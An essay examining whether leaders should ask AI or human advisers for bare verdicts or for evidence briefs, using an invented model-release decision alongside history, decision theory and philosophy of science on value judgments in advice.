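# Short verdicts from AI advisers and the case for keeping judgment with leaders

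## The choice between a verdict and a brief

Leaders rarely study a question alone. Ministers have officials, chief executives have staff, and some leaders now consult AI systems too. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) reports that Germany's digital minister told a newspaper he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. An adviser, whether human or AI, can recommend a decision or give the leader the material to work one out herself.

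In an invented case, the chief executive of an AI company has twenty minutes to decide whether to release a new model to the public that afternoon. Her engineers have tested it for dangerous capabilities, and the results are so close to the threshold at which company rules forbid a release that the testers cannot tell whether the model has reached it. Her AI adviser has access to the test reports, the company's plans and news about its rivals. If she asks it for one line, it will answer "delay six weeks". If she asks for four pages, it will describe what the tests measured, how far a repeat might move the results, what an attacker could do with the model if the worse reading is right, which safeguards the engineers could add in six weeks, what competitors may launch in the meantime, and what the company has promised its customers. The four pages will not include a recommendation. She has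 time to read them once and think a little.

Real companies face choices of this kind. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two months later, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. That decision was about training, while the invented one is about release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any specific incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

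In the invented case the executive is the *leader*: she holds the authority to decide. The AI system is the *adviser*. It supplies advice and has no power to commit the company to anything, and a human chief of staff could fill the same role. (How much decision-making authority AI systems should eventually receive is a matter of open dispute between the companies that build them, as Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports. A system that could cancel the launch by itself would no longer be an adviser in the sense used here.)

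"Delay six weeks" is a *verdict*, meaning advice that names one course of action. It would still be a verdict if the adviser attached forty pages of reasons. The four pages are an *evidence brief*, which sets out facts, forecasts and considerations without recommending a course. A brief can be as short as half a page of test results.

The executive *adopts* the verdict when she makes it the company's official decision, for instance by telling the launch team to hold the release for six weeks. She *overrides* it if she decides on anything else, such as releasing the model today, delaying it for two weeks, or releasing it to a few dozen vetted customers.

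*Deference* is narrower than adoption, because it depends on why she agrees. She defers if she accepts the verdict because of its source, without weighing the reasons herself. If she reads the four pages, concludes that six weeks of work on safeguards is worth the lost time, and then gives the same instruction, she has adopted the verdict without deferring to it. The launch team receives the same message in both cases, so it cannot tell whether she deferred.

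### Forecasts, lists and orders

A forecast describes what will happen, often on a condition, such as "if the company releases today, someone will probably use the model in a serious cyberattack within the year". It leaves open whether that risk is worth running. Two executives can believe the same forecast and choose differently because one minds losing the market more than the other. Anyone who turns the forecast into "delay" must also decide whether to accept the risk.

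A list of options (release now, delay, release to a few customers, cancel) leaves even more for the leader to decide. But the line between a list and a verdict is less firm than the definitions suggest, because once the adviser ranks the options, the top one is effectively a verdict.

An order can use exactly the same words as a verdict. In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes noticed that people say "do this" both when they command and when they counsel, and he distinguished the two by the reason given. A command rests on the will of the person who gives it, while counsel rests on the benefit to the person who hears it, and the counsellor has to show how that benefit follows. Hobbes concluded that nobody can be bound to follow counsel, since "the hurt of not following it is his own", and that anyone who promises in advance to follow it has turned it into a command.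 If the company's board required the executive to do whatever the adviser returns, "delay six weeks" would be an order, whatever the board called it.

But Hobbes's reason fits the release case badly. Much of the harm from a bad release would fall on strangers whose hospitals or banks someone used the model to attack. The adviser still cannot stop the executive from overriding it, but she cannot defend doing so by saying that the risk was hers to take.

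*Leviathan* also requires counsellors to make the consequences of an action plain, and to do so "as briefly, as the evidence will permit". A busy executive can cite this rule in favour of short answers, but her critics can point out that the evidence limits how short they can be. Hobbes would hardly have recognised a verdict without reasons as counsel. An executive who acts on one can explain her decision only by saying that the adviser told her to, as if she had obeyed an order.

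### The result of the rejected option

A dermatologist calls a mole malignant. A pathologist then examines the tissue, and within days everyone involved knows whether the dermatologist was right. The cells were already either cancerous or benign when she gave her opinion, and her opinion did not change them.

A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but no comparable test exists for the advice to "delay six weeks", because the company sees only the result of the option it carries out. Suppose the executive adopts the verdict, the engineers add safeguards, and the model is released six weeks later and nothing terrible happens. The delay may have prevented a disaster, or the model may have been harmless all along and the company lost six weeks for nothing. If she instead overrides the verdict and the release goes smoothly, no one will know what flaws the engineers would have found with more time,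 or how many customers would have left while waiting.

Statisticians have a compact way of writing this down. For a unit *u* (a patient, a school class, a company on a particular day), let Y<sub>t</sub>(u) be the outcome if the unit gets treatment *t*, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) the outcome if it gets the alternative *c*. The effect of choosing *t* over *c* is the difference:

Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)

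Nobody can observe the outcomes of both *t* and *c* for the same unit. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In the release case, *t* is delaying and *c* is releasing today, so one of the two outcomes will always be missing.

Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that cases are alike. A person who flicks a light switch off and on feels sure they know both outcomes, because the room was the same a second ago in every way that matters. The other is to give some of a large number of cases the treatment and the rest the alternative, then compare the averages, as a drug trial does. This shows the average effect but not the effect on any one patient.

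Neither way helps the executive much. If she releases the model after six weeks, she won't learn what would have happened had she released it today, because by then the engineers have changed the model and competitors have moved. Her company's previous model had different weaknesses, so its release is a limited guide. Averages are hard to estimate because a company makes only a handful of such decisions a year, and no company chooses at random which of its models to hold back.

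Anthropic's delay shows how little can be judged from visible results. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported, but the cause of the rise is unclear. The shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed. Amodei stressed the drawbacks of waiting. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays". Whether the safety gained justified the delay depends on what would have happened had training started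 on time in November, which nobody will see.

The contrast with medicine needs a qualification. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that when a decision changes what happens, outcomes can be seen under only one of the possible decisions. Diagnosing a mole under a microscope is a different sort of task, but somebody must first send the mole to the laboratory. If a dermatologist wrongly calls a mole harmless and orders no biopsy, the mistake may stay hidden for years. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, include the diagnosis of patients among the tasks where past decisions hide the truth about some cases. Bail decisions likewise hide some of the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

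A hospital can partly check its doctors' judgment by biopsying some of the moles they cleared. A company cannot check a release decision this way, because it cannot both release and withhold the same model on the same day. Some medical advice, such as "operate now," cannot be checked with a biopsy either. High scores in diagnosis, whether by doctors or machines, come from questions with checkable answers, so they are only partial evidence of skill at giving advice such as "delay six weeks."

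In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) examines mathematically whether a long series of decisions can distinguish good advisers from bad ones. A decision-maker and an adviser repeatedly face the same kind of choice. An outside observer sees the adviser's recommendation, the decision-maker's choice, and the outcome of that choice, and has to work out which of the two knows more.

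In his simplest example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3, so the risk is worth taking when the chance of a 3 is above one half. Both parties honestly pick what looks best to them. The table shows two possible worlds, one in which the adviser knows everything the leader knows and more, and one in which the leader has that advantage.

| Share of decisions | What the observer sees | True chance of a 3 if the adviser knows more | True chance of a 3 if the leader knows more |
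|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Both prefer the safe option; it pays 2 | 0 | 2/5 |
| One third | Adviser urges the risk, leader plays safe; it pays 2 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| One third | Both prefer the risk; it pays 3 four times in five | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The second column is the same in both worlds, so the observer can't learn which world he is in, however long he watches. This matters in the middle row, where the leader refuses the risk and the observer sees a payment of 2 in either world. If the adviser knows more, the risk was worth 2.6 on average, and her caution lost value. If the leader knows more, it was worth 1.8, and she was right to refuse.

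The result is less bleak when the adviser speaks first, one option is safe and both parties care only about winning the comparison. Babichenko proves that a scoring rule can then identify the better informed of the two in the long run. In the proof, the better-informed leader takes the risk whenever she can tell that the adviser's recommendation is the worse choice, even if the adviser recommended the risk. In the release case, she would be releasing a model she believes to be dangerous to show everyone that the adviser was wrong. The rule also requires an option with a known payoff, and delay doesn't qualify because its payoff depends on what competitors do. It also requires one party to know everything the other knows, which is not true of either party in the release case.

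Forecasts are easier to grade than verdicts. If both parties state what they expect from the option the leader takes, an observer can measure how far each forecast was from the result, and over many rounds the better-informed party's forecasts will be closer. Unlike a bare verdict, an evidence brief can include such forecasts ("if the company delays, its engineers will find another serious flaw within six weeks"). A good forecasting record is some reason to trust the adviser, though it covers only the options people took. An executive who wants to defer to the adviser because of its past verdicts has much less evidence than a patient choosing a dermatologist.

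### What is at stake in the twenty minutes

The case raises three questions. What does the executive keep by judging for herself, when the adviser may already have read everything she would read? How much worse will her decisions be if she relies on her own judgment and the adviser is more accurate, meaning that the options it names would on the whole turn out better by her own standards? And who is responsible for the result once she has adopted the verdict? Hobbes thought that whoever asks for counsel is its author and cannot fairly punish the counsellor for it, but he was writing about human counsellors, who could at least be punished.

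The best case for a leader taking the adviser's verdict is that if the adviser weighs the evidence better than she can in twenty minutes, other people will be harmed by her insistence on deciding for herself. The best case for judging is that the choice depends on which risks the company may impose on strangers, that later results are unlikely to show whether the adviser was right about this, and that she cannot honestly explain the decision to those strangers if she never weighed the reasons for it.

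## Why leaders ask for the bottom line

Leaders wanted one-line advice long before AI could supply it. In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work* (1942), US Army colonel Archer Lerch told staff officers to study a problem, compare the possible actions themselves, and bring their chief the best one, worked out so fully that he had only to approve or disapprove it. They could consult each other about the details, but not the chief.

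Lerch preferred a single document, ready for signature, with no explanation attached. He didn't count a memorandum addressed to the chief as completed staff work, but he did count a letter for the chief to send to someone else. By this standard, even "delay six weeks" is unfinished, and the adviser in the release case should draft the message to the launch team for the executive to send.

Lerch's reasons for completed staff work still sound sensible. Inexperienced officers ask the chief what to do because it is easy, most often when the problem is hard. The hardest problems then reach the chief in pieces, and he ends up doing his staff's work. Completed staff work gives the staff more to do, but it frees the chief and spares him half-baked ideas and long memoranda. Lerch thought it also helped officers sell good ideas. Before handing in a paper, the officer had to ask himself whether he would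 sign it in the chief's place and stake his professional reputation on it.

But Lerch assumed that a chief would usually recognise the right answer and would ask for an explanation if he wanted one. That is plausible for a commander who once did the same job as his staff. The executive in the release case cannot rely on recognising the right answer, because even her testers cannot tell whether the model has reached the threshold. An AI adviser also has no career at risk if its answer is wrong.

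According to the headnote of a later reprint, military and civilian organisations have copied the memorandum countless times since the Second World War. The headnote gives no figures, and it is unknown how closely those organisations followed the doctrine.

### The president's version

The White House also tries to get hard questions onto one page, but it treats disagreement differently. The staff secretary controls the papers that reach the president. *The Office of the Staff Secretary*, by Tenpas and Hult, draws on interviews with people who have held the post. Jerry Jones, who served under Nixon and Ford, recalled that a decision paper usually offered four or five choices, and that he sent it to the offices most likely to object. He described his job as killing ideas, and considered an idea worth considering if its "natural enemy" could not kill it. He then wrote the president a very short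 cover memo listing who had seen the paper and which choice each of them recommended.

Presidents differed in how much they would read. Nixon hated decision memos of more than a page. Alonzo McDonald, deputy chief of staff under Carter, favoured a summary of two or three pages that defined the issue, made a clear recommendation, showed how far the advisers agreed and gave the decisive evidence.

Carter's decision to shrink his own staff shows how much of a decision is made before the memo reaches the leader. In July 1977 he received four options, with cuts ranging from 20 to 30 percent, and a cover memo that summarised them. He wrote notes in the margins and initialled the 30 percent cut. Carter had promised to reduce waste, so the aim was his own, but his aides had developed the options from research and assumptions that he knew little about. Hamilton Jordan, who presented the memo, had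 objected to the cuts proposed for his office. Before Carter left office, members of his staff were saying that the cuts had gone too far.

Even so, a president who reads only a cover memo like Jones's learns that his advisers disagree and who is on which side. The verdict "Delay six weeks" is about as short, but the executive who reads it cannot tell whether anyone who knows the case would object.

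### Three hours a week

Leaders are short of time. In *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria tracked 27 chief executives of companies with average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. For thirteen weeks, each executive's assistant recorded the executive's activities in fifteen-minute units, day and night, for a total of nearly 60,000 hours.

On average, the executives worked 62.5 hours a week and attended 37 meetings, which took up 72% of their working time. They spent the other 28% alone, but 59% of that time came in blocks of an hour or less, and only 18% in blocks of two hours or more. On these averages, a chief executive has about three hours a week to read something long and think about it without interruption. Porter and Nohria conclude that chief executives cannot make, or even ratify, most of their companies' decisions directly.

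The sample is small, and all the executives had attended a workshop for new chief executives at Harvard Business School, where the study was based. The diaries also recorded only how executives spent their time, so they can't show whether executives made better decisions when they had more of it.

Executives cause some of the shortage themselves. They admitted that many hour-long meetings could have taken thirty minutes, or even fifteen. One executive spent 10% of working hours alone, while another spent 48%. The headline of Moore's *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time* (2018), a *Fortune* report on the study, calls for better time management. The diaries therefore give good reason for short verdicts on the many routine matters that reach a chief executive, but less reason for a short verdict on releasing a possibly dangerous model, because she could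 cancel two meetings and read the four pages properly.

The timing of a leader's reading can matter as much as the amount. James Cicconi, staff secretary to George H. W. Bush, once had a long and excellent memo on Middle East strategy to pass on. He learned that Bush would read and understand such a memo on a weekday but would gain far more from it at Camp David, where he read his papers alone on the porch early in the morning. Memos sent there came back with extensive notes in the margins, and sometimes with a memo from Bush in reply.

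### Formal and real authority

A busy leader can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. They observe that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

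In their model, a leader and a subordinate face several projects that look identical at first. At least one is so bad that a leader who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick blindly. Both can work to find out what the projects are worth. If the leader finds out, she picks the one best for her. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends the one he likes best. She could refuse, but she approves it because any other choice would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, while the leader has only formal authority.

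Let *p* be the chance that the leader finds out, *q* the chance that the subordinate does, and *B* the value to her of her best project. The subordinate's favourite is worth less to her on average, a fraction α of *B*. The more closely their aims match, the nearer α is to 1. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*q*α*B*

Taking the verdict can be sensible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose *B* is 100, and the adviser is well informed (*q* = 0.9) and wants much the same as the leader (α = 0.8). In twenty minutes, the leader has a one-in-ten chance of working out the best option herself. Her own judgment then contributes 10 points and the adviser's recommendations 64.8, for a total of 74.8. If she approved only what she had worked out herself, she would get 10. A full day's study that raised her chance to one in two would bring the total to 86,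 but she may have better uses for the day than gaining 11.2 points.

When the leader has only twenty minutes, the adviser has real authority over 81% of such decisions, and the leader benefits from accepting this. But the model overstates how much the executive would lose by refusing in the release case, because it treats doing nothing as worth zero. Holding back the release is one of her options and may be the best one.

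The result also depends heavily on α. If the adviser's favourite were worth only a fifth as much to the executive as the best option, the same day of study would gain her 32.8 points. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader knows how closely the subordinate's aims match hers, but the executive has to guess because she can learn little about this from the adviser's past verdicts.

Overload makes the leader less likely to find out for herself. Aghion and Tirole write that a leader with formal authority over too many matters "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects." Urgency has the same effect. They add that company directors who take no interest in an annual report until it arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it, as do outside examiners with a thesis. The executive has twenty minutes on the day of the release, but she could have avoided this by asking weeks earlier what the engineers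 would do if the results came out close to the threshold.

Another of the model's arguments for leaving decisions to subordinates applies less well to AI. A subordinate who expects the leader to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a leader who interferes less gets more initiative from her staff. An AI adviser will presumably write its next four-page report even if she ignored the last one. But the engineers who run the tests may still lose motivation if she keeps overruling them.

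### The Columbia slide

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. While the shuttle was still in orbit, engineers had presented their analysis of the strike to mission staff on slides.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined one of those slides in its report that August. The headline was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds reassuring. The Board drew on an analysis by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, who pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage. The important fact, at the bottom of the slide, was that the engineers estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, while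 the test data behind their model came from pieces of 3 cubic inches. The foam was 640 times larger, or about 400 times by a later estimate, so the tests were of very little use for judging the damage to the wing.

The Board found that supporting information drops out as reports pass from analysts to middle managers and then to senior leaders. It thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

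Critics of the bottom line can fairly cite this case, but its defenders can reasonably reply that one bad summary does not discredit all summaries. Tufte's better headline, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models", has nine words, the same as the original. McDreeamie Musings' *Death by PowerPoint*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical slide with only one line, saying that the foam was more than 600 times bigger than the test data. Managers would have learned more from either than from the whole original slide.

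The slide also recommended no course of action, so it was not a verdict. The engineers' advice to get pictures of the wing in orbit was close to one, and it was short and sound. Spaceflight Now lists three requests for images by NASA engineers or managers. Shuttle programme managers refused the engineers' request, and the Board concluded that the engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures they needed to prove it.

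The slide was one failure among many, and a clearer one might not have changed their minds. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board explained elsewhere in its report that NASA's management had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. In a transcript quoted by The Cynefin Co, the chair of a 24 January meeting repeatedly says that the foam poses no safety concern and cuts off an engineering manager. No higher-level leader felt a need to investigate the damage, according to a summary of the accident's lessons published by the Department of Energy.

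Even given the defenders' reply, a manager who saw only the headline could not have known whether it was the misleading version or the accurate one. Lerch expected the chief to ask for an explanation when he wanted one, but a reader who sees "conservatism" has no reason to ask, as he would if he saw "irrelevance". A leader can rely on short advice only if the person or system that shortens it keeps the facts that would make her want to know more.

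An AI adviser could help by bypassing some layers of management. In the release case, it reads the engineers' reports directly, so no middle manager can soften them first. But it still has to choose which facts to include in a one-line answer, and the executive will not see the ones it leaves out.

### What leaders ask AI for

Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, if only for a second opinion. Euronews reported that the questions he had in mind included what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite. A chatbot can answer both without telling him what to do, by giving him facts about what other governments did and objections to a view he already holds. His spokesman said Kristersson used the chatbots for general analysis and first assessments and did not give them security-sensitive information.

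Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, was not reassured. She argued that AI systems have no political opinions and only rework views from their training, and that relying on them for simple matters leads to overconfidence in them. Her concern applies even if Kristersson's questions are modest, because it is about where the habit leads. But his account of how he uses chatbots does not show that he has become overconfident.

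British ministers differ in whether they use chatbots for official work. A freedom-of-information request made in April 2026 showed that neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used them for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, though both use AI in private, Tech.eu reported. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice and suggestions of podcasts to appear on. A government spokesperson said ministers steer the work done with AI tools and make the final decisions.

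A minister's real authority, unlike her formal authority, depends partly on what happens to papers before they reach her. For *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of them anonymously. He reports that AI now summarises ministers' briefings, and that the government used it to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review. A minister who never opens a chatbot may therefore still be reading what an AI system kept, and if she does not know that, she has no reason to ask what it left out.

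Military officers also have to decide how far to trust such systems. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks future generals and admirals will come, to learn what makes them trust AI in strategic deliberation. Each officer read descriptions of a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally powerful enemy, then rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. He randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it, so that he could estimate how much each one changed the officers' trust.

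Officers trusted the technology more when it was more precise, with average trust of 0.70 at maximum precision and 0.59 at moderate precision. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for carrying out strikes. They also preferred systems that left humans some control and systems under international regulation. Lushenko takes the results as evidence that soldiers do not defer to machines uncritically.

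The experiment is only indirect evidence about advice. The officers rated a military technology in a fictional war, and none of them had to decide whether to adopt a verdict. Lushenko also ran the survey in October 2023, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now. People who say on a questionnaire that they would judge carefully may still accept a recommendation when they are busy and have twenty minutes to decide.

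Even if senior officers would judge an AI adviser by the same standards, those standards would be harder to apply. The officers learned from Lushenko's descriptions how precise the technology was, but the executive has no such figure for the advice to "delay six weeks".

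## What a verdict decides on the leader's behalf

Suppose the executive had good reason to believe there is a 3% chance that someone will use the model in a serious attack if the company releases it today. She would still have to decide whether the risk was worth taking.

A decision like hers has three parts: the *forecast*, the *value weights*, and the *authority to commit*. The value weights are how much each possible outcome counts for or against an option, and the authority to commit is the power to make one option the company's official decision. An evidence brief supplies the forecast and leaves the other two parts to the leader. A verdict combines a forecast with a set of weights, so a leader who defers to it keeps only the authority to commit, and perhaps only in the formal sense that Aghion and Tirole described.

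### Two leaders and one forecast

Let the delay cost 1 unit, which covers lost sales, ground lost to competitors and whatever customers go without for six weeks. Suppose that a serious attack would be 50 times as bad, and that six weeks of work on safeguards would certainly prevent it. If *p* is the chance of an attack after a release today, releasing costs 50*p* on average and delaying costs 1. Releasing is the better choice only if:

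50*p* < 1, or *p* < 2%

A leader who thinks an attack would be only 20 times as bad as the delay should release whenever the chance is below 5%. The threshold is always the harm from the delay divided by the harm from an attack. The table gives the average harm from releasing for each leader, to compare with the delay's harm, which is set at 1.

| Chance of an attack | Leader who counts an attack as 50 | Leader who counts an attack as 20 |
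|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5: release | 0.2: release |
| 3% | 1.5: delay | 0.6: release |
| 6% | 3.0: delay | 1.2: delay |

At a 3% chance of attack, the two leaders choose differently, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. An adviser that answers "delay" at 3% has in effect treated an attack as at least 33 times as bad as the delay, even if nobody chose that number.

The executive cannot work out the number from the verdict. A verdict of "delay" could come from a forecast of 3% and a weight of 50, or from a forecast of 6% and a weight of 20. If her own weight is 20, she should reject the advice in the first case and follow it in the second.

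The leaders' different weights don't always change the decision. At a forecast of 10% both would delay, and at 0.5% both would release, so neither would lose anything by getting only a verdict. A bare verdict is a problem between 2% and 5%, where their weights lead to different decisions. The release case may well fall in such a range, because the test results are so close to the company's own threshold.

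The calculation also depends on a second forecast, of how much the delay would reduce the chance of an attack. Suppose six weeks of work would only halve it, from 3% to 1.5%. For the leader who counts an attack as a loss of 50 units, the delay would avert an average loss of 0.75 units but cause a loss of 1, so even that leader should release.

Most of the harm from an attack would fall on strangers, so the ratio between the costs is partly a judgment about how much the company's losses matter compared with other people's.

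### Drugs, belt buckles and polio vaccine

An adviser might hope to avoid all this by sticking to the facts. The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that even scientists could not do so. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued in four steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
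3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

So scientists make value judgments as part of their job. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence.

Rudner argued that we would want far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they set a significance level. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real effect, and Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would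 not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

His argument applies to verdicts and also to statements that recommend nothing. If the engineers in the release case report that "the model has not reached the threshold", they have decided that borderline results are good enough to support that statement. An evidence brief made of such statements would also contain hidden weights.

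Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should instead report how probable each one is and let the people who use the result make the value judgments.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong answer for their purpose. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey.

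Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability, and many statisticians of his day thought that often no number could be justified. The engineers may likewise have test results they can describe but no sound way to turn them into "3%".

For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In the release case this rule favours delay, however unlikely an attack is, because the worst result of delaying is a loss of only 1. Jeffrey called the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism, though he thought it might suit some decisions and regretted that nobody could say which. A leader who receives only "delay six weeks" cannot tell whether the advice came from a forecast or from a rule like Wald's, and she might accept one and not the other.

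Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's answer. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and that acceptance requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His reply is consistent, but it leaves unclear what a scientist is doing when she writes "3%" in a report.

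In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but revives its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She starts from a more general assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results, and she repairs his argument about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. An expert can privately remain undecided between 2% and 6%, for example, but must put something in the report.

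*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, for example, lists the words that US intelligence analysts may use for each range of probability. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5%, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. If the executive's bar is 2%, she can't tell from "almost no chance" whether the probability is above or below it. If her bar is 5%, an analyst torn between 4% and 6% will in effect make her decision by choosing the phrase.

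A number would help the leader more than a phrase, and a range with reasons would help even more. Somebody would still have to decide which tests to trust and how wide to make the range, so Steele is right that an adviser cannot remove every value judgment. But a leader who reads "between 2% and 6%, mainly because we could not repeat one test" can see what remains uncertain and weigh it herself, which she cannot do if she is told only "delay six weeks".

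### Advisers who may not recommend

Some institutions separate forecasts from recommendations by rule. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, set out the American version in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He wrote that intelligence officers should keep decision-makers well informed, draw their attention to facts they may be neglecting and, on request, analyse alternative courses "without indicating choice". According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent wanted analysts to have their own organisation because he saw no other way to stop them from fitting their analysis to their bosses' wishes and fears.

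The CIA still tells the public that it does not make policy or recommend it. The ODNI directive does not ban recommendations outright, but it forbids analysts to let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgments. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a government web page.

Kent wanted analysts to know what leaders care about. Intelligence, he wrote, "cannot serve if it does not know the doer's mind". In the release case, for example, an adviser that knows the executive's bar is about 2% will spend its effort finding out whether the chance is 1% or 4%, rather than whether it is 20% or 30%.

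The political scientist Willmoore Kendall thought that Kent had still kept analysts too far from decisions. In a 1949 review of the book, he complained that intelligence officers treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which they only had to read out. He saw little use in predicting that General de Gaulle would come to power in six months. He wanted analysts to explain what would determine whether de Gaulle did, and which of those factors the United States could influence. He also objected that analysts who had to leave domestic matters alone would never examine alternatives to existing American policy.

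Leaders can get most of what Kendall wanted without asking for verdicts. An adviser can say, "If the company delays, its engineers will probably find another flaw", which is about something the executive can change but is still only a forecast. The current directive partly reflects Kendall's view by asking analysts to address factors that affect "opportunities for action".

Davis writes that the distance between analysts and officials grew when the CIA moved from Washington to the Virginia suburbs in the early 1960s, and that Robert Gates, who headed the agency's analysis from 1982 to 1986, tried to reduce it. Gates complained that analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. Experienced analysts on Davis's training course invoked Kent's name to resist Gates. fp21, a group that works to reform American foreign policy, says that decades of reviews have recommended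 closer ties, though it also credits Kent's model with creating the objectivity that would make such ties safe.

Kent's worst mistake is a good argument for leaving the decision to someone else. In September 1962 his office judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would place offensive missiles in Cuba. The introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a collection of Kent's essays, recounts that John McCone, the director of the CIA, disregarded this estimate and pressed for U-2 spy plane flights, which found the missiles. Even a leader who believed the estimate could have ordered the flights if she thought that missing the missiles would be far worse than sending planes for nothing. If her advisers had told her only "no flights needed," they would have hidden that choice from her.

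A rule like this does not protect analysts from a leader who dislikes their findings. Just Security reports that in 2025 the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the National Intelligence Council to revise an assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The council softened the language but kept its judgment. Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy within days of the revised version's release. Leaders who have to justify a decision in public have a motive to control the forecast as well as the weights.

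The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, has a similar rule. Its principles require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", even when they cover facts that matter to particular policies. The panel usually describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change did almost exactly what Jeffrey recommended. It estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, or 300 billion tonnes for an 83% chance. Governments had to decide whether the better odds were worth the deeper cuts in emissions. Full neutrality is still hard, because a panel that studies some policies and not others has already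 narrowed the choice a little.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasted the *issue advocate*, who tries to narrow a leader's choice to one option, with the *honest broker*, who tries to widen the choice or make it clearer. If a visitor asks where to eat, the advocate names a restaurant and the broker describes the restaurants in town. Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to advocates who present their own preference as something that science requires. An adviser who says "The tests show that the company must delay" does this, because the tests cannot measure how bad a delay is.

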